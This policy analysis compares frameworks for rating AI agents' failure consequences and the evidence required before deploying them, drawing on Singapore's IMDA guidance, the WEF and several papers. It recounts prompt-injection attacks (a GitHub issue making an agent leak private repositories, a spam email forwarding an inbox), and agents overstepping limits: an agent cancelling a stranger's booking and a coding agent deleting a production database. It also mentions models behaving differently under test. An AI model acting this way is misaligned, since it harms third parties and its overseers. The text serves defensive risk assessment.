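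### Singapore scales the measures and sets no ceiling

Singapore's government is more permissive. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital development minister announced the framework at Davos on 22 January. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, maintains it and issued version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

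IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to assess and limit the risks first, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls, and inform and train users. How strong these measures should be depends on the impact and likelihood of a failure, which IMDA breaks down into factors such as whether the agent's actions can be undone. IMDA accepts that some tasks are unsuitable for agents, but it sets no general limit on acceptable risk. Each organisation estimates the residual risk and decides whether to accept it.

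One of the framework's case studies describes Dayos, a company that sells business automation. Dayos replaced its own IT help desk with an agent after scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, including repairs to the mappings between business systems, it writes a diagnosis and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes production deployments and changes to security or permissions. The framework would have allowed Dayos to give the agent more autonomy, but the limits Dayos set are roughly those the cyber agencies would have wanted.

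Terminal 3, a data privacy company, goes further and uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses are eligible, and the most it may pay out in total. Separate hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. Terminal 3 says this eliminates the risk of the agent leaking such data. That may be nearly true, but the system would presumably still pay a false expense claim that met all the rules. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither gives a failure rate.

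IMDA's advice on testing is more useful than its general principles. It tells organisations to test whole workflows repeatedly, in conditions close to production. The tests should check whether the agent completes the task, follows procedure, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs. In one example, the consultancy Knovel tested the claim that users of an internal agent at the property company City Developments could obtain only information they were authorised to see. Knovel used seven accounts across four business domains and asked increasingly indirect questions about information that was off limits to the account, such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. It then compared the replies with those that authorised users got. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether the agent would fill in the rest.

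Google and several Singapore agencies ran similar trials on agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent that helped people apply for social assistance included personal details the application did not need in a significant number of cases. Another sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to. The second finding is especially useful because it suggests a specific control, a list of permitted websites.

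IMDA does not say how many trials are enough, what counts as a pass, or how independent the testers should be. MDDI said in January that IMDA was preparing separate guidelines for testing agents, which might fill some of these gaps.

### OpenClaw, an agent nobody had hardened

IMDA comes closest to specifying evidence in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study of a single product. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its use has grown rapidly since its release in November 2025. The case study lists its weaknesses. By late April 2026, a public database held more than 400 reported vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over ten of them critical. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, the agent can read any file that the user can, including stored passwords and keys. In a shared Slack channel, it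 may take instructions from anyone present. Security researchers had found more than 800 malicious add-ons in its public marketplace by mid-February.

IMDA advises against using the open-source version in mission-critical environments, including core production systems and systems that handle sensitive data. The cyber agencies give similar advice, but IMDA objects because the product is experimental, while the agencies make no exception for better-built agents. In a footnote, IMDA says that mission-critical work calls for enterprise-grade systems with built-in identity management, policy enforcement and data controls.

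Before anyone deploys OpenClaw, IMDA recommends:

- setting pass and fail criteria in advance, based on specific risk scenarios
- trying forbidden actions on purpose, because a network restriction that exists on paper may not work under the actual system settings
- checking that the request for human approval still appears late in a long task, and that the agent behaves properly when the person refuses
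- testing whether the safeguards survive prompt injection, especially where the agent uses third-party add-ons

Each of these produces a result that others can inspect. The second would have uncovered the token at PocketOS. IMDA also wants the off switch, the logs and the limits on outgoing traffic kept where the agent cannot change them.

### An authorisation record with a place for evidence

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, puts evidence into the approval process itself. Its authors propose a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, one for each use of an agent in a particular workflow. Its seven sections cover:

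- the agent's identity and scope
- its operating context
- its authority
- its controls
- its evaluation evidence
- its monitoring
- the sign-offs

The same agent in two workflows would need two profiles, which fits the view that assurance belongs to the configured system.

The organisation first assigns a risk tier, which determines an assurance level. That level determines what evidence the organisation needs before release and before any later increase in the agent's authority. The evidence must come from the exact configuration that will go live, hold up across repeated runs, and cover every event with serious legal, financial or security effects. A named risk owner and the deployment owner must both sign the release. No critical limit may rely solely on another AI for oversight. NIST is cited for the emphasis on realistic testing before deployment and on tying results to a specific version.

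Like IEC 61508 and DO-178C, the World Economic Forum bases its tiers on the consequences of failure, but it doesn't specify the evidence each tier requires, as DO-178C does with its list of objectives. It expects each organisation to map the tiers to its existing risk categories and approval rules, so two companies could put the same agent in the same tier and then require very different tests.

The proposed order of the steps could also cause trouble. The architecture is specified before the final risk classification because an agent's risk depends partly on its tools and on the checkpoints in front of its important actions. This makes sense for tools, since an agent that cannot reach the payment system can't misuse it. But at that stage the checkpoints exist only as a design, and letting a planned approval step lower the tier would break Srivastava's rule that ratings should be inherent.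 The pharmaceutical company MSD may face the same problem, because its case study for IMDA lists human oversight among the factors that decide how much scrutiny an agent gets.

### Which texts ask for evidence?

Most of this guidance describes controls, such as logging every action or requiring approval for deletions. Much less of it covers evidence that the controls work. A company can truthfully report that a person approves every payment even if that person never reads the requests.

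| Text | What it grades | Evidence it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The purpose of the system | Tests before sale against thresholds chosen in advance | The thresholds |
| Joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate | The risk of the task | Simulated attacks, and tests of whether the agent can bypass its safeguards | What counts as low-risk, and what counts as a pass |
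| Agent framework, IMDA | Impact and likelihood of failure | Repeated tests of whole workflows in realistic conditions | The number of trials, the pass mark and who tests |
| OpenClaw case study, IMDA | The setting, from personal experiments to public services | Attempts at forbidden actions, with pass criteria fixed beforehand | The criteria |
| Authorisation profile, World Economic Forum | A risk tier | Repeatable results from the exact configuration released | How much evidence each tier needs |
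| Risk tiers memo, Caputo and colleagues | Expected harm | Risk estimates with a safety buffer | The level of risk that society will accept |

Only the last three make evidence central to the decision, and none of them is binding. The EU's requirement will be binding, but only for the listed uses and regulated products.

There is a reasonable case for mandating particular safeguards. Caputo and colleagues compare two ways of connecting safeguards to tiers. Under a risk budget, a developer may choose any safeguards that bring the measured risk below a limit. In their example, which uses arbitrary numbers, one safeguard costs $500,000 and means people extract dangerous help from a model 10% less often. The developer would compare this with other ways of achieving the same reduction, and might then set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below the limit.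 Under the alternative, a regulator chooses the safeguards. This is less flexible, but it may be better while nobody can measure the safeguards' effects well, or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

For agents, it makes sense to require some safeguards outright and also to test them. Any organisation should be required to remove an account-wide token from an agent that edits web domains, because removing it takes little effort and the benefit is obvious without a study. Someone should still test whether the replacement token can delete a storage volume it isn't supposed to.

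### Should agents do high-consequence work yet?

The cyber agencies would limit agents to low-risk work until evaluation matures. The World Economic Forum would expand an agent's authority as evidence accumulates, and IMDA leaves the decision to the organisation that bears the residual risk.

A company keen to automate may underestimate the case for the agencies' position. If the available tests are poor, requiring more of them at higher stakes may add paperwork without providing better evidence. A model that behaves differently under test could pass them all. Attackers will look for the cases that the testers missed, and a severe failure may be impossible to undo. A flat rule also leaves less room for argument than a graded one. A team that wants to launch next week will usually find some evidence that its agent is ready, and the people judging that evidence often work for the same company.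 In many cases the organisation also loses little by waiting, because a fixed script or a human can do the job.

People who would allow agents to do more can answer that a ban on high-consequence work has no clear end, since the agencies don't say what mature evaluation would look like. The ban also depends on people correctly recognising low-risk work, and tasks change. In the agencies' own procurement example, someone reviewed the agent's permissions only at the start, while other agents gradually came to rely on its output. A graded process would at least give a company a reason to review the agent again. Doing the work without an agent isn't always safe either, because people and scripts also delete databases.

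Specifying what the evidence is supposed to prove resolves much of this disagreement. The agencies are right that nobody can currently show, to a high standard, that a model will make good decisions in every situation it might meet. It is much easier to show that an enforced control holds, such as a fixed limit in a payment system, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model knows it is being tested.

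An agent could therefore reasonably do some high-consequence work now, provided that enforced controls keep the worst outcome tolerable however badly the model behaves. Terminal 3's payroll agent may meet this condition, depending on how well the company has tested the limits on it and how much damage the agent could do within them. An agent that decides which production volumes are safe to delete does not meet the condition, because its safety depends on the model's judgement. The agencies' advice to wait seems right for that kind of work.

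## Rating the consequences of an agent's failure

An organisation can't call a task low-risk until it has worked out the worst thing the agent could do while carrying it out. A poor guide to that risk is how modest the task sounds. For example, the press reported in August 2026 that an AI agent an Australian man was using to book gym classes had taken away a stranger's place in the queue.

### The waiting-list incident

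A man whom the reports call Andrew was using OpenClaw to book gym classes. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent first found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and the booking system accepted the request because the gym's API did not properly check who was cancelling whose booking. This moved Andrew up to third. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that when he asked the agent to put the person back, it replied that it couldn't.

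The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) points out in a notice of 11 August that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The directorate calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, meaning that an agent meets an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted.

The harm was small, but anyone who rated the job as "book a gym class" would have missed that the agent could affect another customer and do something it couldn't undo.

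### Listing every action the agent can cause

A rating therefore starts with the agent's possible actions. Srivastava asks for an inventory of everything the system can cause, with a privilege level, scope and limit for each entry. This inventory is usually longer than the list of the system's tools.

One tool may need several entries, because its inputs can change the harm. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on small language models, therefore assigns risk to the whole call, including its inputs. Deleting one calendar event is a nuisance, but the same tool with the "recurring" option deletes the whole series. Tool names also mislead. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) describe an AI-suggested rating of "harmless" for a browser search tool, which did not account for an option to write the results to a file. They also warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the command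 for reading data, may not be read-only.

Credentials add more entries to the inventory, even when nobody meant the agent to have them. At PocketOS, the stray token alone would have required an entry for deleting production volumes. To find such entries, an engineer can log in with the agent's permissions, search everything the agent can read for keys and passwords, and look up what each one allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised. The inventory should include every action the credential permits, since the agent can take those actions without authorisation.

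If the agent can ask another agent to make a payment, the payment belongs on the first agent's list too. Srivastava proposes limiting how far agents can pass work along and forbidding any agent from holding authority that the agent delegating to it lacks. Unless software enforces that rule on authority, the rater has to trace every chain of requests to its end.

The hardest entries to write are those for other people's systems. Andrew could not have learned from the gym's documentation that the agent could cancel a stranger's booking, and he had no business probing the gym's software to find out. He could accurately have written only a broad entry, such as "anything the booking service accepts from a logged-in customer". Agents that operate a computer through its screen need similarly broad entries because, as IMDA notes, they can do whatever a person could do with a computer and a browser.

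Published lists of agent actions and risks help people include entries they would otherwise forget. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating sub-agents, and includes regulatory filings, which have legal effect and can't be taken back. A risk register in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) includes badly written queries that overload a database, so even an agent that only reads data can cause an outage.

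### Can anyone undo it?

Srivastava gives each action one of four reversibility classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No external effect | Adding up figures in memory |
| R1 | Automatically reversible | Renaming a file that only the agent uses |
| R2 | Reversible only with effort or compensation | Refunding the wrong customer and recovering the money |
| R3 | Irreversible | Sending customer records to a stranger |

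Other authors use the same letters differently. Waghmare and Sufi have five classes, R0 to R4, so "R3" is ambiguous unless the scheme is named.

Under their conditions, an undo is exact only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the change can already restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a message that a customer has already read fails the last condition, however easy the deletion is. IMDA gives the example of an agent that enters into a contract or a sale, which creates obligations that remain even if the database record is deleted.

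At the gym, the agent lacked the authority to restore the booking. Staff could perhaps have put the person back by hand, in which case the removal would be R2 for staff until the class began and R3 afterwards. A rater therefore has to ask who can carry out the recovery and whether they can do it in time.

Undoing an agent's action can restore the original state and still destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files, let a second writer make later changes, and compared ways of undoing the first edit. Restoring the saved copy brought the original back but erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and the procedure stopped for a decision when they overlapped. In another test, the documented way of undoing a git commit failed to restore a merge that had been in progress, although Waghmare and Sufi's draft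 registry had listed commits as exactly reversible.

### From five ratings to one class

For each action, the rater imagines the worst credible outcome and records how badly it would hurt someone, how many people or systems it would reach, how fast the harm would arrive, whether anyone would notice, and whether anyone could undo it. The outcome then gets a consequence class. Srivastava's scale runs from 1 (low) to 4 (severe), and each organisation has to decide what the steps mean in its own business. A workable version would be:

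- **Class 1 (low):** an inconvenience that costs nobody much
- **Class 2 (moderate):** a limited loss that the organisation can make good
- **Class 3 (high):** a serious loss to many people, or one that stops a business from operating
- **Class 4 (severe):** death, serious injury, or a loss from which the victims can't recover

On this scale, the lost place in the queue is class 1, and three months of lost bookings at PocketOS would have been class 3.

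Speed and detectability determine how large the harm gets before anyone stops it. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, was over before anyone could intervene. An agent that overpays each of 500 daily refunds by $20 loses $10,000 if somebody notices after a day, and $300,000 if nobody notices until the accounts close after 30 days. The rating should cover the whole run of payments, since a $20 error alone would rate no higher than class 1. When it is unclear whether anyone would notice in time, Srivastava assumes that nobody would.

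Srivastava calls a consequence *high-consequence* if its severity is high or severe, or if it is irreversible. In the paper's invented example of a refund agent, paying out money wrongly is a moderate harm that the company can partly reverse, so it is not high-consequence. Showing one customer another customer's account is also a moderate harm, but it is irreversible, so it is high-consequence and stricter rules apply. Taken literally, the definition would also cover a lost gym place and every e-mail an agent sends, which seems too strict for trivial effects. The method allows exceptions to its rules if each has a written reason, an approver and an expiry date, so a company could make one for routine replies to customers.

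### Why a good safeguard leaves the class alone

An untested backup clearly shouldn't lower an agent's class. It is harder to decide whether a safeguard that has passed its tests should, and its builders may reasonably feel they have earned a lower class.

Suppose an agent is in class 4 because it could empty a company's bank account, and a separate server reliably rejects large transfers. If the company moves the agent down to class 2 because of that server, it will also start requiring only class 2 evidence about the server, even though the lower rating depends on it. If someone updates the server's software a year later, the lighter tests could miss a fault, and the agent would still be in class 2.

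A safeguard can prevent most harm but still let the worst failures through. Srivastava compares two versions of a fictional agent that fails in 4% of sessions. Without a limit check, 80% of those failures cause harm, with an average loss of 60 units of money. With the check, only 1% cause harm, but the average loss rises to 70 units because the failures that get through are the larger ones. The expected loss falls from 1.92 to 0.028 units per session. The check therefore belongs in the estimate of residual risk, but it doesn't make the failures that get through any less severe.

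A team that wants a lower class can take access away. Without the credential, the action disappears from the inventory.

Srivastava defines inherent risk under the agent's "intended authority", but a $100 cap on refunds could be part of that authority or a control to ignore. It helps to ask how much the agent could lose if the check enforcing the cap failed. An agent that pays refunds from a separate account holding $2,000 can lose $2,000. An agent with a key to the main account can lose whatever is in it if the server that blocks refunds above $100 fails, and the agent's class should reflect that. The distinction isn't exact, because a bank's software also enforces the account balance. But the bank does that for every customer, and a mistake in the agent's configuration won't switch it off.

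Backups raise the same problem, because whether a deletion is R1 or R3 depends on whether a backup exists. Waghmare and Sufi record an underlying class for the deletion and override it only if the software confirms a saved copy before the agent acts. Basing the consequence rating on the underlying class, and residual risk on the override, keeps the two separate.

### Four kinds of access

These ratings are illustrative, and the details of a real system could change any of them.

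| Access | Worst credible failure | Reversibility | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch folder | Deletes files that a script can recreate | R1 | 1 |
| Sole copy of a firm's design files | Overwrites it | R3 | 3 |
| Token that reads customer records | The records reach an outsider | R3 | 3 |
| Administrator key | Deletes systems and backups together | R3 | 4 |
| Refunds from an account holding $2,000 | Pays out the whole balance wrongly | R2 | 2 |
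| Open transfers from the main account | Sends the company's cash to a fraudster | R3 | 4 |
| Isolated test server | Breaks the server | R1 | 1 |
| Control system of a working chemical plant | Injures people | R3 | 4 |

The rating for files depends mostly on whether other copies exist. People sometimes keep the only copy of something in a folder called "temp", so someone should look inside the folder before rating it class 1.

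The read token is in class 3, even though reading changes nothing and would be R0 by itself, because most agents can also send information elsewhere, and nobody can recall a leaked record. An agent with an administrator key can delete things, but it can also give another party standing access. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for agents under attack that takes such access into account. For example, if an agent creates a new account for an attacker, the account will still work after the company cancels the original key.

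The company can recover at least part of a refund because it knows its customers, but it usually can't recover a transfer to a stranger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists moving funds as irreversible. The main account is in class 4 on the assumption that losing the money in it would put the company out of business. A bigger firm might rate the same loss as class 3.

The test server's low rating is justified only if the server is isolated. Many test servers hold a copy of real customer data or a credential that also works in production, and either should raise the rating. At a chemical plant, how quickly engineers can restore the system hardly affects the rating, because restarting the software doesn't help an injured worker.

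### Access that is worse in combination

The read token shows why it isn't enough to rate actions one at a time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes an agent that has access to private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. An attacker who hides an instruction in the content can make the agent fetch the private data and send it to them.

A single credential can account for most of the consequences of an agent's failure. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that was reading the issues, or problem reports, on a public GitHub repository. One issue contained an instruction to copy data from private repositories into a public pull request, which is a proposed code change that anyone can read. The agent was able to do so because its token gave it access to every repository.

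Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

In Meta's example, a spam e-mail tells an e-mail assistant to forward the contents of the inbox to an attacker. The developer can block this by letting the assistant read e-mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or restricting whom it can write to. An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data and write to anyone should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

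Willison welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers attacks that delete things or make payments, as well as those that steal data. But in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that the middle property covers any system that matters, so an agent without it could change only things like a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply works, but it depends on deciding which systems matter, and Andrew would probably not have thought of a gym's waiting list as a sensitive system.

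The rule is about attackers, and Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. One design it approves is a coding agent that changes production systems but reads only trusted material. At PocketOS, a very similar set of permissions was enough to lose a database, and no attacker was involved as far as the public accounts show. Meta's travel assistant satisfies the rule partly because a person confirms each booking. That confirmation is a safeguard, which an inherent rating doesn't count, so for that rating the agent has all three properties. Having all three is a good reason to raise an agent's class, but having only two shouldn't lower it.

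Later proposals build the idea into software. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that checks for forbidden combinations of permissions. In its example of a fictional company, an agent that can read the database loses its permission to send external e-mail or make web requests. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten forbidden combinations for agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. An add-on that reads stored credentials and another that sends data out may each be acceptable, but together they make credential theft possible. This check considers only what the add-ons can do, not whether the agent reads untrusted text. That is sensible for rating consequences, because hostile text can appear in almost any document.

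The order of actions also matters. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has read private data could leak it by putting it in the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that moves outgoing requests to the highest class after the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The rule would have paused all 29 for approval, while a simpler rule that asked for approval whenever the agent wrote something would have caught 18. The other 11 catches depended on treating web requests as a possible way for data to leave. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895.

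### Averages, splits and other ways to get the class wrong

An agent should get the class of its worst action or combination of actions. The most common arithmetic mistake is to average the classes of its actions instead. An agent with nineteen class 1 actions and one class 4 action averages 1.15, which rounds to class 1, even though it can still take the class 4 action.

Multiplying ratings for severity and number of people affected is no better, because on 1-to-4 scales a death that affects one person (4 × 1) gets the same product as a trivial annoyance that affects thousands (1 × 4). Srivastava forbids composite scores and never multiplies such ratings.

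Average losses can mislead in a similar way. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million, the average loss is $10 a task, which may look acceptable even to a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million. Srivastava therefore also requires at least one severe but plausible scenario for every high-consequence entry, with its assumptions written down and no probability attached.

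Rating a system's agents separately can put the system in too low a consequence class. Alhindi describes a team of agents that pays a firm's suppliers. One agent reads supplier e-mail, another checks invoices against the firm's records, a third approves payments and a fourth makes them. Rated alone, the e-mail agent looks nearly harmless. But the agents pass text to one another, so an instruction hidden in an e-mail may reach an agent that can approve a payment. Before the team ran, Alhindi traced which agents could pass information to which others and found unsafe combinations that checks on single agents had missed. Live runs confirmed them.

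Splitting work between agents is still good engineering. In Alhindi's team, no single agent can both approve and make a payment, so an attacker has to mislead two. This safeguard counts when assessing residual risk, but the consequence class applies to the whole group of agents that can send each other text, share memory or use the same credentials.

Broad categories can also contain severe actions. Dayos, the automation company in Singapore's case study, put password resets and access requests in its lowest tier because it rated them low in severity and fully reversible. That is probably right for most staff, but if the agent resets an administrator's password for an impostor, the company can change the password again and still not take back the information the impostor has read. A separate entry for privileged accounts would fix this.

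Vendors' labels are no substitute for this work. Many tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, come with hints about whether they can only read data or can also destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes and compared them with their draft ratings. The hints and ratings differed for 118 tools, and the hints gave the lower class for 33 of these.

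The draft ratings can also be disputed. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi is a co-author, so this comparison doesn't measure accuracy, but the reasons for the differences are useful. They included whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could undo it. Srivastava's hypothesis that trained reviewers would agree more often than chance remains untested.

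An organisation can at least settle those assumptions in writing before the rating starts. It can also have two people rate the agent separately, one from outside the team that wants to launch it. If they disagree, the higher class should stand until someone writes down why the lower one is right.

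## Choosing the evidence for each consequence class

Once an agent has a consequence class, somebody has to decide how the class changes the evidence required. A higher class should change more than the number of tests, because another hundred trials add little if the set-up was unrealistic or the testers were under pressure to pass the agent by a deadline.

### Six ways to ask for more

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay suppliers from its main account. A separate payment server will refuse any payment above $10,000 unless a manager has approved it. Before granting access, the company can ask for stronger evidence about that limit in six ways.

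Higher stakes can require a different kind of evidence. For a payment limit enforced by a server, a document describing the limit is the weakest evidence. The server's actual settings are better, and a log of the server refusing forbidden payments sent by an engineer is better still. None of these would reveal a second route to the money, so at high stakes someone should also analyse the whole workflow. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) proposes identifying hazards in the agent's workflow, deriving safety requirements from them, and turning those requirements into rules on data flows and sequences of tool calls that software can enforce.

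The company can also lower the threshold, which is the highest failure rate it will accept. The calculation resembles the one for a SIL. Suppose the company will tolerate one large wrongful payment in ten years and expects the agent to attempt 20 a year:

20 attempts a year × P(limit fails) = 0.1 wrongful payments a year

P(limit fails) = 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005

The limit can be allowed to fail once in 200 attempts. If one such payment would bankrupt the company, the company might tolerate only one every 1,000 years, and the limit could then fail only once in 20,000 attempts. Few companies could run enough trials to show a failure rate that low, so the kind of evidence has to change as the stakes rise.

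More realistic tests are a third option. Testing an agent on a mock payment server provides weaker evidence than testing it on a copy of the live server with the agent's real permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes reporting, with every test result, how closely the test matched the real tools, data, permissions and failure conditions.

The tester can be more independent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes four outside organisations working inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. Independent testers can still do shallow work, so they should say how far others can rely on their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes levels of such assurance for audits of AI companies, and notes that auditors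 in other industries offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance.

Finally, the company can require a more senior approver and make the approval expire sooner. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A payment agent doesn't need such an elaborate process, but the person who approves it should at least have the authority to accept the loss it could cause.

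### Statuses, levels and rules in R-BED

Srivastava has the most detailed scheme for connecting evidence to consequences. It keeps separate records of the test results, the assessment of what they prove, and the decision. A passed test doesn't automatically establish a claim, and even an established claim doesn't authorise anything by itself.

Every important claim has one of four statuses:

- **Supported (bounded):** adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the stated versions, population, period and conditions
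- **Refuted:** sound evidence shows that the system violated a required condition
- **Unresolved:** crucial evidence is missing, too uncertain or not independent enough
- **Not applicable:** someone has written down why the claim doesn't apply, in a form that others can review

For a claim about a rate, the tester must set the threshold before the test. The results support the claim only if the upper confidence bound, the highest rate they leave plausible, is no higher than that threshold. A claim can therefore remain unresolved even if the agent never fails in a short test, and Srivastava insists that an unresolved claim does not mean the agent is safe.

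Two further scales describe who produced the evidence and how well anyone has shown that a control works:

| Level | Independence of the evidence (I) | Assurance of the control (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It comes from the team that builds or runs the system | The control exists |
| 1 | It comes from a separate team in the same reporting line | Reviewers find that the control works outside the model's judgement, leaves the model no way round it, and fails safe |
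| 2 | It comes from an internal function with its own reporting line | Its measured performance under stated challenges meets thresholds fixed in advance |
| 3 | It comes from an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | An I2 or I3 party has verified those measurements |

If the developers of the payment limit test it thoroughly themselves, their evidence is I0 and the limit can reach L2 but not L3. If an outside firm only reads the design, its evidence is I3 but the limit stays at L1. The developers' log is better evidence of whether the limit works, though the outside firm's certificate may look more impressive.

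Srivastava has eight authorisation rules. Five apply to every system in much the same way. For example, each authorisation needs a named authoriser and an expiry date, and nobody may record residual risk as zero. The other three add requirements when a consequence is high or severe, or irreversible:

- Full deployment must wait while any claim tied to that consequence is unresolved.
- A restricted deployment must name an enforced control, with evidence that it works, that stops the harm from reaching people. Limiting the agent to a small share of customers isn't enough, because those customers could still suffer the harm.
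- Some of the evidence must come from outside the team that builds or runs the system, and the approver must be neither the evaluation owner nor the business owner. The record must also cite specialist security and privacy assessments where those are in scope.

Any control that the argument relies on for such a consequence must reach L2, and Srivastava expects L3.

At PocketOS, the first of these rules would have blocked the coding agent. Losing a production database was a high-consequence outcome, and no evidence supported the claim that the agent lacked any credential that could cause it. But the rule works only if somebody writes the claim down, and nobody seems to have done so.

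The maximum length of an authorisation depends on the class and the evidence. Srivastava's defaults allow up to 90 days for class 3 or 4 if the controls are below L2, the evidence is stale or unresolved, or the harm might occur before anyone notices. With verified controls and current evidence, the limit is 180 days. For most class 1 and 2 cases, the limit is a year.

Classes 3 and 4 have the same authorisation rules, so losing a customer list and injuring a factory worker require the same minimum evidence. The rules seem too coarse at the top of the scale.

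### Should autonomy or consequence set the grade?

Four other recent schemes also require more evidence for some agents than for others. They differ on whether an agent needs more evidence because it could do more damage or because it works with less supervision.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, grade by consequence:

| Tier | Consequence | Examples | Evidence and oversight |
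|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easily verified | Information retrieval, drafts that a person reviews | Light self-assessment |
| Moderate | Limited | Research assistance, scheduling | Standard evaluations and automated monitoring |
| High | Significant but recoverable | Code deployment, managing financial accounts | Extensive structured testing and documented oversight |
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure | Formal safety analysis, independent attack tests, and a person who can step in before the harm becomes irreversible |

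The system passes through six phases, from specification to monitoring, with a check between each phase and the next. If it fails a check, it goes back a phase. Syed and colleagues would base the time within which a person must be able to override a critical agent on the fastest credible route to harm, rather than set a fixed limit. At PocketOS that route took nine seconds, so a developer watching the screen would not have counted as oversight.

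*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) grades coding agents by autonomy. At L0, the agent only suggests code. At L2, it can edit files and hand them back without approval at each step if it verifies or flags everything it claims to have finished. At L4, it merges and deploys code unattended, which requires independent test results and signed records of where each piece of code came from. An agent automatically loses a level if its results get worse.

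Their data are good evidence for the gates. In 45 sessions by one developer, an estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended with no check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 to-dos complete after editing, 186 of them with no check in between. The prototype misses checks that the developer made by hand elsewhere, which inflates these figures, but it also counts failed checks as checks, which lowers them. The larger problem is that none of the gates covers what the agent's credentials could delete, so the PocketOS agent could have verified every edit and still had the token.

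*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) defines five readiness levels by autonomy, from an agent in a sandbox (0), through one that prepares actions for a person to approve (2), to one that runs approved workflows under continuous monitoring (4). Separately, an evaluator scores twelve aspects of the system, such as tool safety and failure behaviour, from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and replayable). High-risk aspects should score at least 3, which means that software enforces their controls while the agent runs.

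In Sure's payment example, an agent prepares a $75,000 payment for someone who may request payments but may not approve any above $50,000. The system must hold the payment and record which condition failed. The evaluator then adds the missing approval and replays the request to confirm that it goes through, because a server that refused every request would pass the first test.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes an agent along four axes: autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls. The evidence for each axis can be Level 1 (the institution's own documents and settings), Level 2 (its own tests) or Level 3 (tests by a qualified outsider). The overall level is the lowest of the four, so an agent with levels of 3, 3, 2 and 1 is Level 1. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) argues for the same principle in high-risk workflows, with hard gates where good results elsewhere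 cannot offset a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles* suggests Level 3 for higher-risk agents, but lists how assurance levels should reflect risk as an open research question.

The next table applies the published definitions to three agents that none of these authors discuss:

| Agent | Readiness, Sure | Autonomy tier, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | Risk tier, Syed and colleagues | Consequence class |
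|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears a scratch folder unattended | 3 or 4 of 4 | T4 of T0 to T4 | Low or moderate | 1 |
| Reads customer records to answer staff questions | 1 | T0 | Low by the examples, critical by the definition | 3 |
| Prepares transfers from the main account for a person to approve | 2 | T2 | High by the examples, critical by the definition | 4 |

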